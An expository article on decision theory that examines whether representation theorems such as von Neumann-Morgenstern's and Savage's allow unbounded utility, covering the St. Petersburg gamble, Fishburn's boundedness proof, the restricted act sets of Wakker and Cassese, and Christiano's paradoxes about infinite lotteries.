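# Which Utility Functions Fit an Agent's Beliefs: Unbounded Utility, Possible Lotteries and Representation Theorems

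## Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. The agent is usually a person, but can be anything that deliberates and acts. Under the orthodox version, expected utility theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. A result's utility is its value to the agent, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. Some of the theory's mathematical foundations, but not others, allow utilities to grow without limit, so that for every good result there is another a million times better.

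Those foundations are representation theorems, which are proofs that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility, for some probability function and some utility function. Several of these theorems rule out unbounded utility. At least one allows it, provided the agent's beliefs fit the utility function. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which gambles the agent must have preferences about.

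### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is a result described as fully as the agent's preferences require. If the agent cares about the weather, an outcome might be "a dry week in Bangkok" rather than just "a week in Bangkok". A lottery assigns outcomes probabilities that sum to 1. It is a simple lottery if only finitely many outcomes have a probability above zero. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1.

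A mixture is the lottery that results from choosing among other lotteries with given probabilities. For example, lottery P gives a holiday in Amsterdam with probability 0.7 or Bangkok with 0.3, and lottery Q gives Amsterdam with 0.2, Bangkok with 0.3 or Cardiff with 0.5. Playing P with probability 0.6 and Q with 0.4 gives Amsterdam with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same arithmetic gives 0.3 for Bangkok and 0.2 for Cardiff. (The probabilities come from Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a computer-checked treatment of the theorem below.) The theory treats this two-stage gamble as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with those odds. A finite mixture combines finitely many lotteries, and a countable mixture combines an infinite list of them, one for each whole number.

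The agent's preference relation is its ranking of lotteries. The basic notion is "at least as good as". The agent strictly prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B but not the reverse, and it is indifferent between them if it considers each at least as good as the other.

A utility function u gives every outcome a real number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

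EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. To find the numbers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* uses a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Suppose the agent likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Offer it a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is 0.75. There is nothing special about 0 and 1, however. Put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok has to be 4.

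| Lottery | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility (scale 0 to 1) | Expected utility (scale 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 | 1.9 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 P + 0.4 Q | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 2.7 |

Both scales put the lotteries in the same order. On either scale, the value of the mixture is the average of the two lotteries' values, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. For example, 0.6 × 0.225 + 0.4 × 0.725 = 0.425.

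### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

So far nothing justifies averaging. An agent might care about the worst case only, or pay extra for certainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the missing argument in 1944, by starting from the ranking alone. In the form now usual, their axioms are these, for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A.
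- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: for any probability p above 0, A is at least as good as B exactly when the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some mixture of A and C is worse than B, where both A and C have probabilities above 0 in each mixture.

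The theorem is that a ranking of simple lotteries satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that A is at least as good as B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that if v represents the same ranking, then v = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b. The change from the 0-to-1 scale to the 1-to-5 scale above was such a transformation, with a = 4 and b = 1.

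The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. It ends up with A again, but with less money.

Independence is harder to defend, because sensible people violate it. In one version of an example by Maurice Allais, there are 100 tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many people choose the option with the $2,500 prize. But in both cases the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option is chosen, so an agent that satisfies independence would not switch.

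Continuity also has doubters, because it implies that a person would accept some probability of death, above zero, for the sake of $10. Plenty of people say they would accept no such risk, but would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

The proof shows how far the utility scale can extend. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* sets it out for simple lotteries over any set of outcomes, finite or infinite. The better of two reference lotteries has the value 1 and the worse has the value 0. Anything ranked between them gets its value by Ramsey's method. Anything better than the top reference point has the value 1/α, where α is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between the top reference point for certain and an α chance of the better thing, with the bottom reference point otherwise. For example, if Cardiff is the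 top reference point and Amsterdam the bottom, and the agent is indifferent between Cardiff and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a voyage round the world, with Amsterdam otherwise, the voyage has a utility of 1,000. Things worse than the bottom reference point get negative values in a similar way. Extending the scale leaves the earlier values unchanged.

Continuity guarantees that α is above 0, but none of the axioms limits how close to 0 it can be. A further outcome could have an α of one in a million, another an α of one in a billion, and so on without end. Utility is then unbounded, meaning that no two real numbers enclose all its values.

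An agent with unbounded utility can satisfy all four axioms as long as every lottery is simple. The expected utility of a simple lottery is a sum of finitely many finite terms, so it is always a real number, and any two real numbers can be compared.

### Preferences first, numbers second

Daniel Bernoulli, who put forward an early version of expected utility in 1738, began with the utility of outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, as the History of Economic Thought Website stresses, reversed the order and began with preferences. In their theorem, the agent has preferences among lotteries that satisfy the axioms, and the utilities are a compact way of writing those preferences down. The scores of 0.725 for Q and 0.225 for P therefore describe the agent's preference for Q rather than explain it.

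So whether utility can be unbounded is a question about an agent's preferences, not about the size of some inner feeling of satisfaction. An agent's utility is unbounded above if there are two outcomes, one better than the other, such that for every positive whole number n, there is a prize so good that the agent prefers a 1/n chance of it, with the worse outcome otherwise, to the better outcome for certain.

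Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, like the odds of a fair die. Later theorists, among them Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, read them as the agent's own degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this as a difference of interpretation, but it matters a good deal when the question is which gambles an agent takes seriously.

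### The St. Petersburg gamble

Trouble begins with lotteries that are not simple. The standard example is 300 years old. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, posed it in a letter of 1713 with a die, and Gabriel Cramér simplified it to a coin in 1728, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In its modern form, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player receives 2ⁿ. The probability of that is 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected value is

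½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which exceeds every finite number. Yet the player has an even chance of winning just 2, a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4, and only 1 chance in 512 of winning more than 1,000. Few people would give up their savings for one round.

Cramér replied that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that beyond some enormous sum more coins are of no further use. This puts a bound on utility. If nothing above 2³⁰ coins (a little over a billion) is worth more than 2³⁰ coins, the expected value of the gamble is only 31. He also noted that money prizes don't need a ceiling, since it is enough for each extra coin to add less utility than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the same remedy using a logarithm, so that every doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility. This function has no maximum, but the Stanford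 Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that it makes the gamble with dollar prizes worth exactly $4. An unbounded utility function can therefore give this particular gamble a finite value.

Logarithmic utility still gives some gambles of this kind infinite expected utility. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the prizes can be raised enough to make up for the slower growth of utility. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the dollar amount, then prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is again infinite. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for each n some outcome has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, but it fails for a bounded one. From here on, the payouts of the St. Petersburg gamble are in units of utility, which could come from money, years of life or anything else.

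Alan Hájek and Harris Nover made this point without using an infinite sum, and *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) starts from their argument. Suppose the gamble ends after n flips, and the player gets nothing if no heads has come by then. This truncated gamble is a simple lottery with an expected utility of n, because each of the n possible flips contributes 1. The full gamble pays the same if heads comes within n flips, and more if heads comes later. So an agent that prefers whatever never turns out worse and may turn out better has to value the full gamble above n. Since this holds for every n, the full gamble is worth more than any finite amount, although every payout is finite.

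Russell and Isaacs argue that the gamble is not worth an infinite amount. Suppose something is better than every finite prize; true love is one of their candidates. An agent that trades it for the gamble is certain to end up with a finite prize, and so certain to be worse off. The gamble therefore ranks above everything finite and below everything infinite. No sure payment or other outcome, real or imaginary, could be worth exactly as much as the gamble.

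### Unbounded is not infinite

Unbounded utility is different from infinite utility, though writers do not always distinguish them. If utility is unbounded, every outcome has a finite value but there is no highest value, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest. Any outcome is some finite number of times as good as any other, relative to a baseline. Infinite utility means that one outcome is better than another by more than any finite multiple, so that any chance of the first, however small, is better than getting the second for certain.

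An agent can have infinite utility with only three outcomes. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and for whom the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. She chooses whichever lottery gives the greater chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. She violates continuity, because any lottery between the aquarium and home is better for her than the park, as long as it gives some chance of the aquarium. No real-valued utility function describes her preferences. But a St. Petersburg gamble requires an endless sequence of better and better outcomes, so nobody can build one from her three.

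This distinction exposes a gap in a common argument for bounded utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the St. Petersburg paradox argues that continuity excludes anything of infinite value, so the utility function must be bounded. The conclusion does not follow, because continuity excludes infinite values but allows finite values that increase without limit. The argument needs the further premise that the agent ranks the St. Petersburg gamble itself. The ranking would then include something better than anything of finite value, which could violate continuity.

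The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem for simple lotteries does not cover this gamble. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* constructs an agent that satisfies all four axioms, even over infinite lotteries, but does not rank those lotteries by expected utility. This is possible because the independence axiom relates a lottery to the parts of a finite mixture, and an infinite lottery is not a finite mixture of its outcomes, so ranking infinite lotteries by expected utility requires a further assumption.

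A theory need not choose between allowing only finite lotteries and allowing all lotteries. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms for a restricted set that can include lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Every expected utility in this set is finite, and utility need not be bounded. It matters who or what determines which lotteries are in the set. In Savage's theory, the agent ranks every assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including assignments that nobody could ever offer. In the theory of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the agent ranks only propositions to which it gives nonzero probability. Jeffrey thought that anyone offering the St. Petersburg gamble was a liar, because no bank could cover the prizes. This raises the question of whether an agent must rank this gamble or only the gambles it thinks possible.

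## Why Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded, and how they can be changed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks lotteries with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory starts instead from preferences among actions, and derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from them. The derivation assumes that the agent ranks a vast range of actions, including the St. Petersburg gamble. Under that assumption, Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded, although he didn't realise it at the time.

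### States, outcomes and acts

A state is a way the world might be, described in enough detail to determine the outcome of each action. The agent doesn't know which state is actual. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which it rains. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, by Gaifman and Liu, discusses Savage's omelette example. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and John has to finish the omelette. A sixth egg may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check.

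| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |

With six outcomes and two states, there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions from states to outcomes. John is considering three of them, but Savage's theory requires him to rank all 36. One of the others wastes the five good eggs if the sixth is good, and makes a six-egg omelette if it is rotten. Another makes a six-egg omelette in either case. This is a constant act, which gives the same outcome in every state. Savage uses constant acts to rank outcomes. John prefers one outcome to another if he prefers the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second.

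### Savage's seven postulates

Savage called his axioms postulates. An event is null if the agent never cares what an act gives in it, and null events turn out to have probability zero. The agent prefers one act to another "given" an event if it prefers the first whenever the two acts have the same outcomes everywhere else. The first five postulates are these:

- P1: The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
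- P2: If two acts have the same outcomes in some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. (The common choices in Allais's example violate this, because the 66 shared tickets make a difference.)
- P3: Given any event that is not null, the agent ranks outcomes in the same order as it ranks them for certain.
- P4: If the agent would rather bet on one event than on another for some prize, it would rather bet on that event for any other prize.
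- P5: At least one outcome is better than another.

P4 lets us infer from an agent's preferences which events he considers more probable. Suppose John would rather win $10 if the egg is good than win $10 if it is rotten. He then considers "good" the more probable event, and P4 requires him to keep the same preference when the prize is $1,000.

Suppose the agent prefers act g to act f, and let x be any outcome, however wonderful or terrible. P6 requires that the states can be divided into finitely many events so that g remains better even if x replaces the outcome of f, or of g, in any one of those events. Twenty flips of a coin, for example, divide the states into 1,048,576 events. If x is death and g is only slightly better than f, twenty flips may not be enough, but some finite number must be. So P6 excludes infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes, as continuity does for lotteries.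 Together with the earlier postulates, it also implies that any event can be divided into parts whose probabilities are in any given ratio. John's two states are too few for this, so he would also need something like the coin flips.

Under P7, if the agent prefers an act f to every outcome that another act g might give, then g is not better than f. If the agent prefers every outcome that g might give to f, then f is not better than g. Both rules also apply to preferences given any event. P7 looks harmless, because g will give one of those outcomes. Baccelli and Hartmann note that it adds something to the other axioms only for acts with infinitely many outcomes.

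Savage used P1 to P6 to derive a unique probability function and a utility function whose expected values rank all simple acts, meaning acts with finitely many outcomes. He needed P7 to extend the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

### The proof that utility is bounded

Savage originally stated his result only for acts with bounded utility, because he thought his postulates allowed unbounded utility functions. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the postulates force utility to be bounded. Fishburn published the proof in 1970, and Kenneth Arrow found that a similar set of axioms has the same consequence.

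The proof assumes that all seven postulates hold and that utility has no upper limit, and derives a contradiction.

1. P6 makes it possible to choose separate events B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.
2. Since utility has no upper limit, there are outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let f be the act that gives xₙ in event Bₙ. The agent has to rank f, because it ranks every function from states to outcomes.
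3. The act f is better than every outcome. Take an outcome with a utility of 10, and suppose for simplicity that the prizes are worth exactly 2, 4, 8 and so on. Now cap f by giving x₁₀, worth 1,024, wherever f gives something better. The capped act is simple and has an expected utility of 11, so it beats the outcome worth 10. Wherever f differs from the capped act, f gives something better than x₁₀, so by P7 f is at least as good as the capped act. So f also beats the outcome worth 10. A higher cap does the same for any other outcome.
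4. Let g be the same as f, except that in B₁ it gives something better than x₁. By the reasoning in step 3, g is also better than every outcome.
5. Every outcome of g is worse than f, so by P7 g is not better than f. Every outcome of f is worse than g, so by P7 f is not better than g. The agent is therefore indifferent between them.
6. But g is better than f in B₁, which has a probability of at least ½, and is the same as f everywhere else. By P2 and P3, g is strictly better than f. This contradicts step 5.

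A similar argument shows that utility is also bounded below. Savage's ranking still includes the St. Petersburg gamble with dollar prizes, but only because more dollars eventually add almost no utility.

The contradiction comes from treating the top of the ranking in two ways. P7 puts all acts that are better than every outcome on the same level. P2 and P3 make any improvement count, wherever the act already stands. Suppose an agent tries to avoid the problem by giving all divergent acts the value infinity. One act pays 1 if a coin lands heads and another pays 2. If both pay nothing on tails, the second is better. If both lead to the St. Petersburg gamble on tails, both have infinite value and the agent is indifferent. But P2 doesn't allow the shared outcomes on tails to make this difference. (Related proofs about lotteries use Countable Independence, a similar rule for mixtures with infinitely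 many parts.)

### Dropping P7

Steps 3 and 5 both use P7, so the proof fails without it. The agent still ranks simple acts by expected utility, but its ranking of other acts can become very strange, as one of Savage's examples shows.

Let the states be the whole numbers. Each number has probability 0, but the odd numbers together have probability ½, the multiples of 3 together have probability ⅓, and so on, which Savage allowed. Outcomes have utilities from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The agent values an act at its expected utility plus a bonus, which is the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of the probability that the act's utility is above 1 − ε. These preferences satisfy P1 to P6. A simple act gets no bonus, because its best outcome has a fixed utility below 1. Consider an act that gives a utility of n/(n + 1) if the state n is odd and 0 if it is even. Its expected utility and its bonus are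 both ½, so the agent values it at 1 and prefers it to a certain utility of 0.9.

Gaifman and Liu would accept a theory that covers only simple acts. They argue that decision theory is for choices among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes, and that the rest is of mathematical interest. But statisticians routinely use distributions over infinitely many values, such as the normal distribution, and Wakker wanted a theory that could include them without bounding utility.

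### Should the agent rank every act?

Step 2 requires f to be in the ranking. One reason to include it is that people have preferences about things they could never do. Someone can prefer meeting Cleopatra to meeting Caesar without thinking that either is possible. Another is that decision theorists ordinarily ask what an agent would choose in hypothetical cases, and it would be odd to stop just when the answer becomes awkward.

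Savage had a further reason to include every act. His agent has no probabilities until it ranks bets, so an event that nobody can bet on has no probability. Leaving out acts because the agent found them improbable would be circular, since it would use probabilities to derive probabilities. The same goes for leaving them out because their expected utility is infinite. *Savage Without Monotonicity* describes his aim as separating belief from taste, and a list of acts that includes every function from states to outcomes depends on neither.

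Expected utility is often defended on the grounds that it protects an agent from exploitation. The forum post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, which draws on joint work with Jingni Yang, notes that this defence no longer covers every strategy if the ranking leaves out some acts. In the comments, the post's author adds that an artificial general intelligence should be able to evaluate all acts.

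The argument from probabilities doesn't show that the agent must rank the act f in the proof, though. A bet on an event has two outcomes, so finding the agent's probabilities requires only acts with two outcomes. Finding its utilities requires only simple acts, which have finitely many outcomes. Since f has infinitely many, Savage could have derived both functions without it. The case for ranking f therefore rests on the appeal to hypothetical choices.

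Gaifman and Liu object that some of these choices make no sense. For example, a traveller goes to the airport to fly to a nearby city, but the flight may have been cancelled. "Arrived by plane at noon" is a possible outcome if the flight leaves. The constant act for this outcome gives it in every state, so the traveller would arrive by plane even if the flight never took off. Gaifman and Liu show that Savage needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, to find a utility for every outcome that some act can produce in a non-null event, but their result covers only simple acts.

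An agent may also understand an act but not believe that anyone could offer it. Jeffrey made this objection to the St. Petersburg gamble. Savage's theory cannot represent such disbelief, because the agent has probabilities for states but not for acts. Even if it could, disbelief alone would not prove that the agent has no preference, as the example of Cleopatra shows. The objection works only in a theory that limits preferences to what the agent thinks possible.

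Ranking every act creates another problem, which bounding utility does not solve. Savage gives every set of states a probability and requires only finite additivity, which means that the probabilities of finitely many separate events add up, but those of infinitely many need not. For example, the states could again be the whole numbers, each with probability 0. If one act has utility ½ in every state and another has utility ½ + 1/n in state n, the second act is better in every state. But the states up to any number N have a total probability of 0, and beyond N the gain is less than 1/N, so the expected gain is less than 1/N for every N. It is therefore zero, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

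Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, describes ties of this kind and money pumps that arise in the same way. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima* argues that, if outcomes form a continuous scale, every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has such ties, although the proof needs an extra axiom of set theory when there are uncountably many states. The usual remedy is to assign probabilities only to a suitable collection of "measurable" events and to require countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of separate events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. With this remedy, the agent already no longer ranks every act.

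### Wakker's restricted list of acts

Most others had blamed P6 and P7 for the bound on utility, but Wakker blames P1, specifically its requirement that the agent can compare any two acts, because he knows of no sensible complete ranking of the divergent ones. Toulet (1986) had already relaxed this requirement in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*. Wakker points out problems that she left open, including how to handle utility that is unbounded both above and below.

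His own solution is a shorter list of acts. It has to contain every simple act and, for each other act on it, some capped versions of that act. The agent's preferences among the acts on the list then have to meet these conditions:

| Savage | Wakker |
|---|---|
| P1, for all acts | P1, for the acts on the list |
| P2, P3 and P6, for all acts | The same, for simple acts only |
| P4 and P5 | Unchanged |
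| P7 | If the states divide into finitely many events, and in each event every outcome of an act is at least as good as what a simple act gives there, the act is at least as good as the simple act (and likewise for "at most as good") |
| No counterpart | Every act on the list is exactly as good as some simple act |
| No counterpart | Truncation-continuity |

Truncation-continuity requires that if an act is better than some simple act, it remains better when its best outcomes are capped at a high enough level. Likewise, if it is worse, it must remain worse when its worst outcomes are raised to a low enough floor. Without this condition, an agent could value an act above its expected utility because of prizes the agent will almost certainly never get.

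Wakker proves that an agent that meets all these conditions ranks the acts on its list by expected utility, and that these expected utilities are all finite even though utility need not be bounded. The St. Petersburg gamble, with prizes measured in utility, cannot be on the list because it is better than every simple act, so no simple act is exactly as good.

The list now depends on the agent's utility function. Suppose an act pays n dollars if a coin first lands heads on flip n. If the agent's utility equals the number of dollars, the act has an expected utility of 2 and can be on the list. If the agent gets a utility of 2ⁿ from n dollars, the expected utility diverges and the act must be left out. The two agents therefore can't rank the same acts, even though they agree about the coin and the payouts. Savage could specify the acts without knowing anything about the agent, but Wakker's list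 can include only acts whose utilities are integrable under the agent's probabilities.

### Kennaway's limits

Richard Kennaway's revision of Savage's axioms starts with acts that have finitely many outcomes, then adds an infinite act as a limit if simpler acts approach it in a sufficiently orderly way. It uses countable additivity and measurable events. In a comment on the forum post about dominated acts, Kennaway says he took the proof of bounded utility as a sign of a fault in Savage's axioms. By his account, the one journal that sent the paper out for review raised no technical objections but rejected it as too slight.

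Kennaway keeps the St. Petersburg gamble and gives it infinite value. A version that yields one more unit in every state also has infinite value, so the agent is indifferent between the two. P2 therefore cannot hold for all acts. Anyone who thinks the extra unit obviously makes the gamble better will find this unacceptable.

Other gambles have no value at all. Suppose the prizes still double, but the player wins on odd-numbered flips and loses on even-numbered ones. If the gamble is stopped after one flip, its expected utility is 1. If it is stopped after two, its expected utility is 0, and the value keeps alternating between 1 and 0 as more flips are allowed. Kennaway's axioms exclude this gamble without mentioning utility, because they are meant to produce utility and mentioning it would be circular. But whether a gamble is excluded still depends on the utilities of its prizes. If the prizes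 were 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the expected utility would converge to 2/9 as more flips were allowed.

### Cassese's derivation of finite expected utility

Wakker's theorem requires every act to be exactly as good as some simple act. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, does without this condition and most of Savage's acts. He starts with a function u that gives the utility of each outcome and a function V that gives each act a real number as its value. The list of acts must contain two constant acts, one with a higher V than the other. For each act and each level of utility, it must also contain the acts made by substituting either of the two constant outcomes in all the states where the original act exceeds that level, or in all the states where it doesn't. Substituting the better constant outcome must never give a lower V than substituting the worse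 one. The list need not contain every simple act.

Cassese calls a bet with oneself a psychological gamble if it spreads stakes adding up to at most 1 over finitely many acts. Its value in advance is the sum of each stake times the V of its act. Its value in a particular state is the same sum with V replaced by the utility u of what the act gives in that state. V and u are coherent if a gamble that is worth at least as much as another in every state is also worth at least as much in advance.

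Cassese proves that V and u are coherent if and only if, for every act f on the list,

V(f) = EU(f) + Φ(f)

where EU(f) is the expected utility of f for some finitely additive probability function, and is always finite. The term Φ is zero for any act whose utility is bounded.

The St. Petersburg gamble shows why the expected utilities have to be finite. If the gamble is on the list and the worse constant outcome has a utility of 0, the list also contains the gamble truncated after n flips, which has an expected utility of n. By coherence, V of the full gamble must then be at least n for every n, which is impossible for a real number. So a coherent agent cannot have the gamble on its list. It cannot have the gamble with alternating wins and losses either, because the list would then also have to contain the version with the losses set to 0.

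Cassese calls Φ a bubble, by analogy with the prices of financial assets. Suppose an act gives utility n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Its expected utility is 2, but a coherent agent might value it at 3. If the smaller prizes are set to 0 one after another, the value of the remaining act shrinks towards 1 rather than 0, even though the chance of winning anything approaches 0. Cassese excludes bubbles with a continuity axiom, under which changing an act in less and less probable events makes less and less difference to its value. V is then expected utility, and the axiom plays the same role as Wakker's truncation-continuity.

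Cassese's list depends on utility as much as Wakker's does. It has to allow edits at levels of u, and a steeper u can make the expected utility of an acceptable act diverge. Cassese derives finite expected utility from the premise that every act on the list has a real number as its value. Someone who thinks a rational agent must rank the St. Petersburg gamble will reject that premise.

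## Proofs that no ranking of all lotteries allows unbounded utility

The proof that Savage's axioms bound utility uses most of his postulates, so a defender of unbounded utility can try rejecting one of them. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published several proofs with fewer assumptions to reject. They start with a ranking of lotteries and don't use a utility function. The simplest doesn't even assume that the ranking is complete or transitive. It combines an endless chain of better and better outcomes with a rule about mixtures that have infinitely many parts.

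Below, ½A + ½B is the mixture that gives A or B with equal probability, and an outcome's name also stands for getting that outcome for certain.

### A lottery that ranks below itself

Christiano shows that no preference relation has all three of these properties:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never strictly prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded Utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless chain of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that ½X₀ + ½X₁ is better than X₀, ½X₀ + ½X₂ is better than X₁, ½X₀ + ½X₄ is better than X₂, and so on.
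- Dominance: suppose the agent has two infinite lists of lotteries, and each lottery on the second list is strictly better than its counterpart on the first. Then a mixture of the second list is strictly better than a mixture of the first with the same probabilities.

The subscripts are only labels, so X₄ need not have a utility of 4. A person has such a chain if, for any length of happy life, they would trade it for a 50% chance of some longer happy life and a 50% chance of death today.

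The proof uses this lottery:

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Now replace every outcome in L with a gamble that the agent likes better:

| Probability in L | Outcome in L | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | ½X₀ + ½X₁ |
| 1/4 | X₁ | ½X₀ + ½X₂ |
| 1/8 | X₂ | ½X₀ + ½X₄ |
| 1/16 | X₄ | ½X₀ + ½X₈ |
| … | … | … |

Each replacement is better than the outcome it replaces, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives each outcome the same probability as L does. X₁ comes up only in the first row, with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. X₂ comes up only in the second row, with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and the later outcomes follow the same pattern. X₀ comes up half the time in every row, so its probability is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. The new lottery is therefore L, so L is strictly better than itself, which Antisymmetry rules out.

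The proof rearranges only probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, so their order makes no difference. It never adds up utilities, so it avoids the familiar mistake of rearranging an infinite series that doesn't converge.

Nor does the proof depend on doubling. Suppose the agent dislikes even chances, but would always give up one outcome for a 99% chance of the next, with X₀ otherwise. Then let the lottery give X₀ with a probability of 1%, and make each later outcome 99% as likely as the one before. The same replacements again turn the lottery into itself. (The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas derive a closely related paradox from chains like this.)

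The chain must be endless, though. The usual definition of unbounded utility, in terms of 1/n chances of a prize, is looser, and Maggie can meet it with a single prize, the aquarium. She still satisfies Dominance, because nothing is twice as good for her as the aquarium, so her chain stops there. For an agent whose preferences satisfy continuity, the two definitions are equivalent.

Christiano considers three ways to avoid this result. The easiest is to deny that any such chain exists. But the chain describes somebody's preferences, and Christiano doubts that anyone can reject a preference just because it makes the theory awkward.

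Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, but this violates Dominance even for finite mixtures. Suppose an agent ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 and prefers a 1-in-600 chance of a million dollars to a sure dollar. It must then choose between two coin flips. The first gives it the 1-in-600 bet on heads and a penny on tails. The second gives it a dollar on heads and nothing on tails. The agent prefers what the first flip gives on heads and also what it gives on tails. But the first flip offers only a 1-in-1,200 chance of the million, which the agent ignores, so it prefers the second flip.

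The third is to say that infinitely good lotteries can't be compared with one another, or that they are all equally good. Dominance then fails only for infinite mixtures. An agent with an infinitely good lottery doesn't care about an extra dollar in every possible world, as under Kennaway's axioms. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, but some people will not mind, since the agent's prospects were already better than anything finite.

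### A lottery both better and worse than the baseline

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, Christiano needs only a rule that compares lotteries with a single outcome, which is harder to reject. This rule, Weak Dominance, requires that if every lottery on an infinite list is better than a given outcome, then any mixture of them is also better than that outcome, and likewise for "worse".

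The chain now alternates between good and bad: X₁, X₋₂, X₄, X₋₈, X₁₆ and so on. X₁ is better than the baseline X₀. Each later outcome is more than twice as important as the one before, but in the opposite direction. So a gamble with a 2/3 chance of X₁ and a 1/3 chance of X₋₂ is worse than X₀, a gamble with a 2/3 chance of X₋₂ and a 1/3 chance of X₄ is better than X₀, and so on. Consider this lottery:

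M = ½X₁ + ¼X₋₂ + ⅛X₄ + 1/16 X₋₈ + 1/32 X₁₆ + …

Every outcome in M is twice as likely as the next, so any two neighbours make up a gamble with odds of 2/3 to 1/3. If the pairs start with X₁, then

M = ¾(⅔X₁ + ⅓X₋₂) + 3/16(⅔X₄ + ⅓X₋₈) + 3/64(⅔X₁₆ + ⅓X₋₃₂) + …

Every gamble in brackets is worse than X₀, because its bad outcome outweighs its good one. By Weak Dominance, M is worse than X₀. But if X₁ stands alone and the pairs start with X₋₂, then

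M = ½X₁ + ⅜(⅔X₋₂ + ⅓X₄) + 3/32(⅔X₋₈ + ⅓X₁₆) + …

X₁ is better than X₀. Each gamble in brackets is also better than X₀, because its good outcome now outweighs its bad one. M is therefore better than X₀ by Weak Dominance. Both equations describe the same lottery, so the agent strictly prefers M to X₀ and X₀ to M.

Someone could avoid this contradiction by allowing unbounded utility in only one direction, for example by limiting how good outcomes can get but not how bad. Christiano sees little intuitive appeal in this asymmetry. It also doesn't solve the problem with L, because a mirror image of L can be built from worse and worse outcomes.

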